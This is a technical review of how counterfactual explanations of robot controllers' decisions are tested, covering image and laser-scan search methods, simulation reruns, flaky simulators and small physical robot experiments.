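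### An image generator trained on an imitation

A camera picture has thousands of input values, nearly all of which depend on their neighbours. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, trained a neural network called cGen to take a picture and return an altered one. The training reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

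L = α L_g + β L_c + γ L_p

L_g measures how far the altered picture is from the original. L_c comes from a classifier that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and is high when the altered picture looks artificial. L_p measures how far the controller's output for the altered picture is from the output the questioner asked about. Training alternates between cGen and the classifier, while the controller stays fixed.

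Training cGen requires calculating how a slight change in each pixel would affect L_p. The controller must therefore be differentiable, meaning that its output responds smoothly to its input. The controller of the PR2, a two-armed robot, was not differentiable, because it located objects by thresholds and edge detection and moved the robot's hand from one object to the next only if the gap was short enough. Smith and Ramamoorthy therefore trained a neural network to imitate this rule-based controller, and used the network to train cGen. Given a picture in which the last gap was too long, cGen added a green cube to fill it.

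The imitation's response to this picture is no evidence about the real controller, because cGen was trained to produce that response. A green smudge might produce the intended response in the imitation but contain nothing the edge detector can find. Smith and Ramamoorthy also passed cGen's pictures through another network to remove noise, so the picture a person sees differs slightly from the one cGen produced. The informative test is to give the cleaned picture to the rule-based controller. Smith and Ramamoorthy also ran that controller on the physical robot in the altered scenes.

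Smith and Ramamoorthy also tried a version of the method on the simulated Husky. Its controller was already a neural network, so they didn't need to train one to imitate it. The controller predicted the robot's position at each of the next five seconds, and the foil was a straight line of five other positions. In one scene with a green barrier, the altered picture showed two barriers with a gap between them. The predicted positions moved closer to the line but did not reach it. They explain that no demonstration had included a barrier only on the right side of the passage, so the classifier's loss ruled out such a picture.

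Searching with the real controller did not guarantee that the Husky result would pass. The search used a weighted sum, so it could match the foil less closely in exchange for a more realistic picture. The explanation's validity therefore depends on how close the predicted positions must come to the foil, which the tester has to decide before the query.

A comparison of three Husky controllers over ten scenes shows why the controller's output matters as much as the altered picture. One controller had learned from demonstrations without obstacles, and Smith and Ramamoorthy conclude that it did not respond to obstacles. The altered pictures for this controller tended to have every object removed, yet its predictions remained far from the goal. A person who saw only the pictures would think the objects had kept the robot from reaching the goal.

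### Building laser readings from objects

DiCE, the general-purpose tool that gave Remman and Lekkas noise-like laser scans, treats the 180 readings as separate numbers. The TurtleBot3's beams are 2 degrees apart, so a box 30 centimetres wide and a metre away shortens eight or nine neighbouring readings together. A search that treats the readings separately can shorten one to 40 centimetres and leave its neighbours at three metres. In a real room, only a post less than three centimetres thick would do that. Remman and Lekkas adjusted DiCE's settings to keep the scan closer to the original, but the results were still noisy. Their comparison covers only one virtual scene, and they concede that it may favour their own method.

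Their method searches over objects and calculates the readings from them. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe each virtual obstacle: one for its type (circle or rectangle), three for its position and orientation, and two for its size. Five obstacles therefore take 30 numbers. The search begins with 100 random arrangements and scores each one in five steps:

1. Reject the arrangement if an obstacle comes too close to the sensor.
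2. Draw a line from the sensor in each of the 180 directions and record the distance to the first virtual obstacle it meets. This is called raycasting.
3. Merge these virtual readings with the original ones.
4. Run the controller on the merged readings.
5. Calculate the score from two losses.

The search then selects ten arrangements as parents, favouring those with better scores. It produces the next generation by recombining the parents' numbers and changing some at random. It runs for at most 100 generations.

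The hinge loss measures how far the controller's output ŷ lies from the target range, whose limits are B₀ and B₁:

hinge loss = 0 if B₀ ≤ ŷ ≤ B₁, and otherwise min(|ŷ − B₀|, |ŷ − B₁|)

If "forward" means a speed from 0.6 to 1.0, a speed of 0.45 has a loss of 0.15 and a speed of 0.7 has none. The search adds the losses for forward speed and turning speed. The proximity loss, based on the average difference between the merged and original readings, is meant to keep the altered scan close to the original. When its weight is zero, as in the physical tests, the best possible score means only that the action lies in B.

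Remman and Lekkas offer two ways to merge the real and virtual readings. The first, min_distance, keeps the shorter of the two readings for each beam. This is what the sensor would measure if the virtual obstacles were really in the room and nothing else had changed. The second, gen_priority, uses the virtual reading wherever a beam hits a virtual obstacle within the sensor's range, even if a real object stands in front of it. Suppose a beam hits the box in the doorway at 1.5 metres and a virtual wall at 4 metres. Under min_distance the reading stays at 1.5 metres, and under gen_priority it becomes 4 metres, as if the box were not there.

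With min_distance, the search can only add objects, so it could never produce the explanation "If the box had not been there, I would have gone through", even if it were true. With gen_priority, the search could remove the box, but it might remove only half of it if the virtual wall covered only half the beams. Remman and Lekkas used min_distance in all three cases they report after the comparison with DiCE, so their results cover only the effects of adding obstacles.

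### The left-turn case

Remman and Lekkas noticed that their robot often turned left. To find out why, they set up a virtual scan with a box 2.5 metres ahead, for which the controller chose to drive forward and turn sharply left (0.964 for both speeds). They then asked what would make it turn right while still driving fast, defined as a forward speed of at least 0.9 and a turning speed between −1.0 and −0.5. The search, which could add one obstacle, produced 100 explanations. All of them placed it on the left, even when the weight of the proximity loss was zero. Remman and Lekkas suggest that the robot could therefore tell a user that it would go right if an obstacle stood on its left.

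The agreement among the 100 explanations is some evidence for that sentence, because the search was free to put the obstacle on the right or behind the robot. But a listener would care about what the sentence predicts, which is how the robot will act when there is an obstacle on the left, and the search shows only where the obstacle lay in the cases that worked. It may have passed over many left-hand positions at which the robot would still turn left. It may also have missed a few right-hand positions that work, since a genetic search tends to settle where solutions are plentiful.

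Both gaps are easy to close. A tester could place virtual obstacles at 200 random positions on the left and 200 on the right, calculate the readings for each and query the controller 400 times. The results from either side could contradict the sentence, because the search did not choose these positions. Varying the distance of the box ahead would show whether the sentence holds beyond that one starting scan. Remman and Lekkas tested this case only on virtual data, so it is also unknown whether the robot would complete the right turn.

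### Adversarial examples

An altered input that changes the action but matches no possible scene resembles an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. In a well-known case that Freiesleben cites, an image classifier took a turtle for a rifle. He points out that the same calculation can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. It looks for the x′ that minimises

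d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y)

where d is the distance between the inputs, d′ is the distance between the model's output and the desired output y, and λ sets the balance between them.

Freiesleben explains why this calculation so often leads to errors when the inputs are images. The training pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and pictures of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. The same reasoning applies to laser scans, because most combinations of 180 distances do not resemble a scan of any room. The risk is lower when there are only a few meaningful inputs, such as income and age in a loan application, because a small change usually preserves the relations between them.

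Researchers disagree about how closely counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as a counterfactual by another name. Freiesleben objects that a perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals, since some other input would get a different label, but no adversarial examples, since it never errs. In his definitions, an adversarial example must be misclassified but need only be near the original, while a counterfactual must be as near as possible and may be classified correctly. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on how far apart their results can be. Both positions can be right, because a search for an explanation may return an adversarial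 example even if the definitions differ.

Under Freiesleben's definition, the controller's response to a noise-like scan cannot be an error, because no room could produce such a scan and it therefore has no correct action. The extra box that made the TurtleBot3 set off towards an obstacle comes closer to a true adversarial example, since the scene is possible and most people would call the first movement a mistake. Freiesleben regards realistic inputs that are new to the model as the dangerous ones.

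Freiesleben also separates explanations of a model from explanations of the real process in which it operates. A direct query shows only what the model does. If no room could produce the altered input, the result can still interest an engineer, because a faulty laser might return such readings, but it is of little use to somebody who wants to know what to move out of the robot's way. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas add that an explanation based on unrealistic inputs rests on predictions that do not fairly represent the model. A tester can separate these uses by reporting the validity rate separately for altered inputs that some scene could produce. The surest way to obtain such inputs is to start from a complete scene and measure it with a simulated sensor.

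## Rerunning the altered scene in simulation

A simulator can measure a complete scene at every step of a run. It calculates what the robot's sensors would read, passes the readings to the controller, moves the simulated robot as the controller commands and then measures again. A tester can therefore check the claim that a direct query leaves open, which is that without the box the robot would have gone all the way through the doorway. The procedure has six steps:

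1. Reconstruct the original event from the robot's logs.
2. Run the reconstruction and confirm that the simulated robot stops as the physical one did.
3. Restore the controller's memory and any other hidden state to what they were before the box could affect them.
4. Make the change that the explanation names, and no other.
5. Run the controller in closed loop and see whether the foil occurs.
6. Repeat the run with the same random seed and with different ones.

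### Reconstructing the stop

The log has to contain the sensor readings and commands, their timestamps, and the controller version. The tester uses these to place the walls, door, box and robot in a simulated corridor. The box blocked the laser, so the log contains no data about the space behind it, which is the part of the scene that matters most here. If a chair stood there and the tester leaves the space empty, the simulated robot may drive through a doorway that the physical robot would not have entered. Someone therefore has to inspect the room, preferably before anything in it is moved.

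The tester then runs the reconstruction with the box in place. If the simulated robot drives past the box and through the doorway, the simulation lacks whatever stopped the physical robot, such as the dark rubber strip on the threshold. Without this check, the tester would see the simulated robot drive through once the box was removed and wrongly conclude that the box had stopped the physical robot.

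A simulation can also reproduce the robot's stop for the wrong reason. Suppose the tester leaves out the rubber strip but makes the simulated box 20 cm too wide. The gap beside it shrinks from 70 cm to 50 cm, and the robot, which is 40 cm wide, stops because it has too little clearance. When the tester removes the box, the robot drives through, so the false explanation that the box caused the original stop passes the test. The tester should therefore compare the whole run with the log, including the robot's path, its speed and the signals inside the controller. Here the comparison would reveal that the floor sensor triggered the original stop and the laser triggered the simulated one.

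*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated part of this work for self-driving software. The tool records the messages that pass between the software's modules during a simulated driving test, then uses them to rebuild the inputs of the planning module, which decides where the car should go. Tests of the planning module on these inputs consistently detected the same 658 collision failures as the full driving tests, and cut the time to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. The recordings came from simulated drives, so the figures do not cover logs from physical cars.

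Replaying recorded inputs can reproduce the robot's original behaviour (the fact) but not the alternative (the foil), because the recorded readings are valid only while the robot repeats what it did the first time. With the box gone, the robot might drive half a metre further, but the next recorded scan would still come from where it originally stopped, so the controller would be reacting to the wrong position. The altered run therefore has to be closed-loop, with the simulator generating new readings as the robot moves.

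How closely the reconstruction must match the log depends on the prediction. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) offers a way to set the limit. It measures how far the path of any vehicle or pedestrian deviates across repeated runs of the same simulation, and compares the largest deviation with a permissible variance. The doorway plan requires the robot to get at least 20 cm beyond the threshold. Repeated runs that differ by 2 cm can show whether it did, but if they differ by 30 cm, some results will depend on random variation between runs.

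### Restoring what the robot remembered

A controller's action can depend on more than its current readings. A robot may keep a map, a planned route or a timer that makes it wait before trying again, and a neural network with memory carries numbers over from one step to the next. Suppose the physical robot had failed at this doorway twice that morning and marked it as blocked. A simulated robot with an empty map will drive through whether or not the box is there, so the confirmation run fails, and the tester may spend days looking for a fault in the simulated corridor.

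The simplest way to restore the robot's memory in the confirmation run is to start early in the log and let the robot build it up again. If the history is too long to replay, the robot has to save copies of the controller's internal state along with its sensor readings, so the tester can load one.

The altered run should start with the robot's memory from just before the box came into view. If the tester instead loads the memory from the moment of the stop and then deletes the box from the scene, the box is still on the robot's map, and a true explanation may fail the test.

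Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes forward counterfactuals, which start from the present state and describe what could still happen, from backward counterfactuals, which return to an earlier state and let events take another course. "If the box had not been there" is a backward counterfactual, so the rerun has to start from an earlier state. Gajcin uses "horizon" for the number of steps back and notes that it depends on the case. A few steps may be enough to explain a car crash, while a medical treatment decision may require going back months or years.

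Restarting the physical robot before each run in the corridor makes the runs comparable, but it also clears the robot's memory of whatever led up to the original stop. A simulated robot can start every run with that memory intact.

### Changing only the box

Deleting an object from a simulated scene may change more or less than the tester intended. Simulators often store an object's visible surface separately from the shape they use for collisions, so deleting only the surface leaves an invisible obstacle. If the tester installs a newer version of the simulator between the original and altered runs, any difference in the robot's behaviour might come from the new version rather than the deletion.

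Comparing the first set of readings from the two runs catches many such mistakes. With the robot at the same starting point and the same simulated sensor noise, only the beams that hit the box should differ. If other beams differ too, something else in the scene has moved.

### People and other robots have to react

Once the robot acts differently, the recorded movements of the people around it no longer match its behaviour. Suppose a visitor was following the robot down the corridor and stopped behind it when it stopped. In the altered scene the robot drives through the doorway, but a simulated visitor who repeats the recorded path stays in the corridor. If the robot is programmed to wait for the person it is guiding, it will stop beyond the doorway and wait, but the visitor will never arrive. A pedestrian who originally crossed in front of the stationary robot may now walk into it.

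Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*. They used 2,964 eight-second recordings of a robot guiding 60 people through a virtual warehouse, along with the ratings of the robot's competence that those people gave at the time. With this data they built a causal model that predicts from the robot's movements whether a person will find it competent. When the model predicts a low rating, they search for the smallest change in the movements that raises the predicted chance of a high rating above 90%. The result is a counterfactual about people's opinions, such as "If the robot had driven steadily towards the goal, its follower would have thought it more competent."

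To test these predictions, Diehl and colleagues recruited 80 people online, 40 for each of two phases. Each person watched 20 overhead videos, ten with the robot's original movements and ten with altered ones, and rated how competent the follower would find the robot on a scale from 1 to 5. The first phase used scenes in which the model had correctly predicted a low rating. The average rose from 1.96 for the original movements to 3.59 for the altered ones. In the second phase, which used scenes in which the original follower had rated the robot highly, the average rose from 2.69 to 3.42.

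In the altered videos, the follower and the pedestrians moved as they had in the originals, because Diehl and colleagues could not predict how these people would have responded to the altered robot. The robot therefore left its follower increasingly far behind. Diehl and colleagues acknowledge that viewers may have thought the robot was going too fast or coordinating badly with the person. Either impression would lower the ratings of the altered videos, so the real improvement may be larger than the one they measured. It may also be smaller, because a real follower might have lost sight of the robot, or a pedestrian might have got in its way. They suggest repeating the study in virtual reality, where participants could follow the altered robot themselves.

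The robot did not react to the altered scene either, because Diehl and colleagues replaced its movements with averages from their data instead of running a controller. In one of the 20 scenarios, the new path led towards a wall. The ratings are evidence about how people see such movements, but not about whether any controller would have produced them.

A tester without human participants has to program people's reactions. For the visitor in the corridor, a rule such as "stay two metres behind the robot" might be enough if it reproduces the visitor's recorded path when the robot stops as it originally did. The tester should then try a slower and a faster follower. If the robot gets through only with the faster one, the explanation depends on an unstated assumption about the visitor's speed. Another robot in the scene needs its own controller, because two robots that give way to each other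 can both end up waiting.

### Where the randomness comes from

Two runs of the same scene can differ for several reasons. Some controllers choose their actions partly at random. The simulator may deliberately add noise to the sensors or vary the pedestrians' behaviour. Its calculations may also unintentionally give different results from one run to the next.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives examples of two of these. In the first, a program assigns lifts to waiting passengers in a simulated building. The simulation is deterministic, but the program uses a genetic algorithm and can make different decisions in the same situation. In the second, a small wheeled robot called a Leo Rover is simulated in Gazebo, and the simulation software itself introduces variation. The paper lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among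 the possible causes. With concurrency, several programs run at the same time, so their messages may arrive in a different order each time.

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random numbers. If the simulator works properly, two runs with the same seed are identical. If they differ, something the seed doesn't control is varying, and the tester can measure how much. Runs with different seeds show how often the foil occurs under the noise and pedestrians the simulator models. A tester who tries only one seed may pick one where a single noisy reading keeps the robot still.

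Using the same seeds for the original and altered scenes makes the comparison more precise, because each pair of runs then has the same chance events. But this works only if each source of randomness has its own series of random numbers. If the laser noise and the pedestrians share a series, a robot that drives on and takes one extra scan uses up numbers that would have gone to the pedestrians. The pedestrians then behave differently for reasons unrelated to the box.

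### Estimating how surely the foil follows

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) uses repeated simulation in its search for explanations of why a program trained by reinforcement learning chose one action over another. It looks for a short series of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the program would choose the other action.

One of their two test environments, Stochastic GridWorld, is a five-by-five board on which the agent has to shoot a dragon, which it can do only from the same row or column with nothing in between. Trees and walls stand in the middle column. The agent can remove them, but they may reappear at random. An explanation might be that the agent would shoot after moving two squares up, but by the time it gets there, a new tree may block the shot.

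RACCER estimates this risk from rollouts, which are simulated runs from a saved state. It carries out the series of actions A from state x, looks at the action that the controller π chooses in the resulting state x′, and repeats this N times. In her later thesis, Gajcin calls the quantity stochastic certainty and defines it as

certainty = P[π(x′) = a′], where x′ = execute(x, A, W)

Here a′ is the foil and W is the outcome of the chance events. If the controller chooses a′ in n of the N rollouts, the estimate is n/N. The 2023 paper instead reports the uncertainty, which is one minus the certainty. One of its formulas leaves out the subtraction, but lower values count as better in its results.

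The search scores each candidate by combining its uncertainty, the number of actions in the series, and how unlikely the agent would be to take those actions by itself. It discards any candidate in which the agent does not choose the foil.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on 500 cases in Stochastic GridWorld and 400 in Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a grid with icy squares on which its moves sometimes fail. They used ten rollouts for each estimate. The table converts their uncertainty figures into certainties. The partly trained agents were trained for a tenth of the usual time.

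| | GridWorld, fully trained | GridWorld, partly trained | Frozen Lake, fully trained | Frozen Lake, partly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with an explanation | 75% | 78% | 81% | 44% |
| Valid explanations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average certainty | 82% | 74% | 92% | 93% |

The validity rate is 100% by construction, but the certainty is lower because it also accounts for rollouts in which chance leads to a state where the agent does something else. For a fully trained agent in GridWorld, this happened in almost a fifth of the rollouts on average.

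The certainties may still be too high. A search that compares many candidates on ten rollouts each will favour some that were just lucky. If the reported figures come from the same rollouts that guided the search, that luck inflates them. Running new rollouts for the chosen explanation would remove this bias. The averages also leave out the cases in which RACCER found no explanation. GridWorld had 123 of these, and in 80 of them a well-trained agent would never have chosen the foil.

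The comparison with an older method, GANterfactual-RL, is less informative than it looks. That method generates an altered state directly, without a series of actions leading to it. For fully trained agents, its average certainty was 1% in GridWorld and 0% in Frozen Lake. But Gajcin and Dusparic assigned the worst possible value whenever they could not find the altered state among those reachable from the original one. A certainty of zero may therefore mean that they could not run the rollouts, rather than that the agent failed to choose the foil.

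RACCER's rollouts also differ from the closed-loop run needed for the doorway test. The method fixes the sequence of actions in advance and queries the controller only at the end, so the agent might never take those actions itself. Gajcin and Dusparic use the agent's own ratings of the available actions to estimate the probability that it would, and their averages correspond to about 21% in GridWorld and 40% in Frozen Lake. For the doorway, the tester should let the controller choose every action after the box is removed and count the runs in which the robot gets through.

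Some evidence suggests that people can use these explanations to predict behaviour. After seeing RACCER's explanations for GridWorld, 63 people predicted the agent's next action correctly in 76% of cases, compared with 71% for 58 people who had seen explanations from GANterfactual-RL (p = 0.0185). The two groups did not differ significantly when choosing which of two agents better suited a given preference.

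The search takes a lot of computation in larger problems. In her thesis, Gajcin reports that the method struggles with large numbers of possible actions, as in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. Testing a finished explanation takes tens of runs, while finding one may take thousands.

### Simulators that give different answers each time

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are in two open-source driving simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They generated random driving scenes, ran each one ten times and carried out 41,000 simulated drives in all. Most drives had four requirements for the car: stay in its lane, keep its distance from other vehicles, keep its distance from pavements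 and fixed objects, and reach its destination in time.

Amini and colleagues measure flakiness in two ways. Soft flakiness is the difference between a scene's highest and lowest scores over its repeats. A scene is hard flaky if its verdict changes between pass and fail. If the robot's rear edge ends up 25 cm beyond the threshold in one run and 15 cm in the next, the soft flakiness is 10 cm. The scene is also hard flaky, because the doorway plan requires 20 cm. The table gives the share of hard flaky scenes for the requirement that had the most.

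| Simulator and driving software | Scenes | Hard flaky |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA with Pylot, which combines several neural networks | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser, a single neural network | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG with the same driver on an empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driver. The main differences are that the scenes in the last row contain only a road, with no other vehicles or fixed objects, and that Amini and colleagues checked only whether the car stayed in its lane. On that requirement alone, which they measured slightly differently for each row, the rates were about 67% for the second-to-last row and 1% for the last. This makes testing an explanation difficult, because bystanders have to react if the altered run is to be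 realistic, but busier scenes may also be less repeatable.

Two team members watched repeated runs of 40 flaky scenes to see what differed. The simulation broke the laws of physics in only one scene, where the streets disappeared from under the car. In three others, the car stopped for no apparent reason in only some runs. Such stops are one reason to rerun the original scene as well as the altered one. If a car stops by chance in 30% of runs regardless of the scene, a single altered run has a 70% chance of showing no stop and so appearing to support a false explanation.

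Running each scene once also misses failures. With BeamNG's built-in driver, 669 of 1,000 scenes failed the lane requirement in at least one of ten runs, but Amini and colleagues found only 240 failures when they ran each scene once. Most of these setups are fast enough to run each scene repeatedly. A Pylot run took 5.6 minutes on average, so 30 runs would take less than three hours.

The choice of simulator matters too. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenes were potentially flaky in CARLA, but none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator.

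*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded them. This may be reasonable when training a program on clear examples, but it would be a mistake when testing an explanation, because an unstable stop is a finding about the event being explained. Amini and colleagues likewise recommend excluding only runs that break the laws of physics, since the others may reveal real faults in the driving software.

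A second simulator provides a partial check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes digital siblings, a method by Biagiola and colleagues that generates tests on two simulators and prioritises results on which they agree, because these should be less likely to be accidents of one simulator. In the doorway case, though, both simulators might leave out the reflectance of the rubber strip and so agree on the wrong answer.

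### Agreement with the physical robot

These measurements compare a simulator with itself or with another simulator. A simulator that gives the same result every time can still differ from the physical world. Measuring the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a robot's simulated and physical behaviour, requires physical runs. *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated driving tests, mentions that drones behaved differently in simulated and real-world test cases, but gives no figures.

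Differences in procedure can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, as the unequal time limits did in the Toyota Research Institute group's mug task. A fair comparison uses the same starting arrangements, time limit and scoring rule in both settings.

Researchers often summarise such a comparison by the correlation between simulated and physical success rates across several controllers. This correlation can be high even if the simulator poorly predicts the effect of a particular change. Suppose four controllers get through a doorway in 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of simulated runs, and in 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of physical runs. The correlation is perfect because each 20-point rise in simulation matches a 10-point rise in physical runs, but the simulator doubles every difference between controllers.

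A counterfactual explanation compares one controller in two scenes, so the effect of the change is the more relevant figure. If removing the box raises the crossing rate from 0% to 90% in simulation but only from 0% to 20% physically, the simulator overestimates the effect of removing the box, however well it ranks controllers. This could easily happen if the simulator omits the rubber strip. It might rank four controllers correctly by how well they steer and still predict that each will cross once the box is removed.

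More lifelike scenes do not necessarily solve this problem. Reconstructing the corridor from photographs should make the simulated camera pictures more realistic, but the photographs do not show the floor behind the box unless somebody took them from the other side, and a picture of the strip does not show how the floor sensor would respond to it. A learned world model, which is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the robot will sense after each action, carries a different risk. If robots nearly always stopped at this threshold in the recordings, the network was trained on few examples of what happens when one drives on. Its predictions would then be least reliable in the altered run, even if they closely matched the recordings for ordinary runs.

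A tester who can do only a few physical runs should use them for the original and altered scenes rather than for general tests of the simulator.

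## Rebuilding the altered scene for a physical robot

When a tester removes the box from the real corridor, the rubber strip stays on the threshold even if nobody has thought of it. A physical run can therefore expose a false explanation that a simulation would confirm. But the tester has to build the altered scene, and it never quite matches the one in the explanation. Few researchers have tested counterfactual explanations of a robot's decisions this way, and the tests they report are small.

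### Two tests with a TurtleBot3

Remman and Lekkas rebuilt two explanations in a large room, using cardboard boxes as obstacles. For each, they started from a real laser scan and used their search to generate scenes with virtual obstacles in which the controller would choose the foil. They picked one of these scenes, added a box to match it and let the robot drive towards its goal.

| | First test | Second test |
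|---|---|---|
| Original scene | No obstacles, goal straight ahead | Large box directly in front, and the controller chose to reverse to the left |
| Foil | Reverse without turning much | Drive forward |
| Forward speed asked for | −1.0 to 0.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Turning speed asked for | −0.2 to 0.2 | −1.0 to 1.0 (any) |
| Virtual obstacles in the search | Five | Five |
| Physical change | One box in front of the robot | One small box, slightly to the right of the large one |
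| First movement | Backwards | Forwards |

In the first test, all four counterfactuals that Remman and Lekkas show had an obstacle directly in front of the robot. With a real box there, the robot began by reversing. Its turning speed fluctuated, which they attribute to differences between the room and the simulator where they trained the controller. The foil included a limit on turning, and although they plot the robot's actions, they do not say whether the first action stayed within that limit. The run therefore gives better support for "it would reverse" than for the full claim.

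The second explanation was that more obstacles in front would make the robot move forwards. The robot did move forwards at first, but then found its way around both boxes. Remman and Lekkas had hoped it would crash, but the search had scored only a single action, so it gave no grounds for inferring a crash.

Remman and Lekkas see this as a limitation of their method and of counterfactual explanations in general when a robot makes a sequence of decisions. The general claim is too broad, because a search could run each candidate scene to the end in a simulator and keep only those in which the robot crashes. Its explanations would then be about the crash. Such a search would take much longer, since Remman and Lekkas's already tries thousands of scenes with one query each.

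### How much the two runs show

Remman and Lekkas report one path per explanation, which gives almost no information about how often either explanation would hold. But a single run can be informative if its result would have been surprising without the explanation. Suppose a roboticist who had never seen the explanations gave a 60% chance that the robot would back away from a box in front of it, and a 10% chance that a second box would make it drive forward. If a true explanation gives the right first movement 95% of the time, the first result multiplies the odds for its explanation by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. The second result multiplies the odds for the other explanation by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.

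These percentages are invented, and the second may be too low. The robot moved back and forth in front of the two boxes before it drove around them, so it may have been about equally likely to go forwards or backwards from there. If it would have set off forwards half the time with only the large box there, the second result multiplies the odds by only 1.9. A few more runs of the original scene would have settled this, but the paper reports none.

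It reports no sham change either. For the first test, a suitable sham would be to place the same box at the same distance behind the robot. Remman and Lekkas come close to suggesting this when they remark that the controller might be unreliable if obstacles placed only behind the robot could make it reverse. In the second test, the small box could also have been placed behind the robot. If the robot had still set off forwards, the explanation's "in front" would have been wrong.

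The physical scenes also matched the explanations only loosely. Remman and Lekkas describe the first box as "similar to" the virtual obstacle and both physical scenes as "inspired by" the counterfactuals. Each search placed five virtual obstacles, but each test added only one box. This mismatch may be smaller than it sounds, because virtual obstacles can overlap or hide behind one another, and a hidden obstacle changes no readings. But Remman and Lekkas do not compare the scan of the finished scene with the altered input, so if the robot had driven forward in the first test, nobody could have told whether the explanation was false or the box was in the wrong place.

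A loose match is useful when the prediction succeeds, because the robot reversed even though its readings must have differed somewhat from those in the search. The explanation therefore probably holds for more than one exact scan, as a person who hears "an obstacle in front would make me reverse" would expect.

### A cube in the gap

Smith and Ramamoorthy tested their explanations on a physical PR2. To reach a red cube, the robot's left arm has to pass over a row of objects one by one, and it can move to the next one only if the gap is below a threshold δ. In the case they describe most fully, the arm stopped at the third object, a blue cube, because the red cube was too far away. They report that the arm reached the red cube when a green cube was placed in the real gap, as in the altered picture.

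They also say that the controller succeeded in their other altered scenes, one of which needed two extra objects. They don't say how many runs they did, how they positioned the cubes or whether any run failed.

The rule was known, so the right answer was too. If n extra objects divide a gap of length D evenly, each move covers D/(n + 1), and the arm gets across when

D/(n + 1) < δ

With an invented threshold of 15 cm, a gap of 25 cm needs one cube and a gap of 35 cm needs two. Anyone could have predicted the result by measuring the gap, without an explanation. The test could still have failed, because Smith and Ramamoorthy had searched with a neural network that imitated the controller. The physical run showed that a person could build the pictured scene and that the real controller's edge detection could find the cube.

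Two control scenes would have made this a stronger test. In the first, the green cube stands beside the row, where it doesn't shorten any gap, and the arm should stop at the blue cube as before. In the second, the green cube stands in the 25 cm gap, 5 cm from the blue cube. This leaves 20 cm to the red cube, so the arm should move one step further and stop. The second control separates the effect of simply adding a cube to the gap from the real cause, which is a cube that makes every step short enough.

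### Explanations of failed tasks

Researchers have done more physical runs to test explanations of why a task failed. These explanations are often about the physical world rather than how the robot chose its action, but the tests face the same problems of construction and comparison.

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) had robots explain why a cube fell when stacked on another. They learned a causal model from 20,000 simulated drops with random sideways offsets and drop heights. After a failure, the method searches for the nearest combination of offset and height with a predicted success rate above 80%. The robot then explains how the failed attempt differed from that combination, for example "The upper cube was stacked too high."

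To check the model, the researchers ran 36 combinations of offset and height five times each on two robots, for 180 physical trials per robot. An operator returned the cubes to nearly the same position before every trial. Agreement between predicted and measured success rates was 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. Agreement between the two robots was higher, at 85%.

These trials tested the model's predictions but not the explanations, and their results make one of the published explanations look doubtful. In that case, the cube had fallen from 5 cm with an offset of 1.5 cm, and the model gave this a 58% chance of success. The explanation was that the drop was too high, because the model predicted 91% success for drops from between 3.2 and 4.5 cm. But the model's predictions differed most from the physical results at the higher drops, where the physical success rate began to decline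 at about 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than the model predicted. A drop from the recommended height may therefore have failed too. Five physical drops from 4 cm would have been a good test, but the paper reports no physical drops for this explanation.

The same researchers later tested two explanations on a physical robot in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022). The robot stacked three cubes on a fourth. In the first case, it placed the first cube 2 cm off centre. In the second, it placed every cube 1 cm off in each horizontal direction relative to the one below. Both explanations attributed the failure to the first cube. The robot built each tower three times as originally planned and three times with the causal model's correction.

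| | Predicted success | Original runs | Corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cube 2 cm off centre | 36%, rising to 97% | All three towers fell, one at the second cube and two at the third | All three stood |
| Every cube slightly off centre | 40%, rising to 88% | All three towers fell at the third cube | All three stood |

Three runs of each version are too few to settle either case alone, but the two cases together are more convincing. If the corrections made no difference, the chance that all three successes would be corrected runs is 1 in 20 for each tower and 1 in 400 for both. This assumes the runs came in random order, which the paper does not mention.

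The results show that moving the first cube was enough to keep the towers standing, but not that this was the only change that would have worked. In the second case, where the offsets added up, centring the second cube might also have worked, and a comparison run with that change would have shown whether it did. In the first case, the listed correction also moves the first cube slightly in the other horizontal direction, which the explanation leaves out. The paper's more prominent figures, 97% fewer failures for one cube and about 75% fewer for three, come from simulated cubes dropped without any robot.

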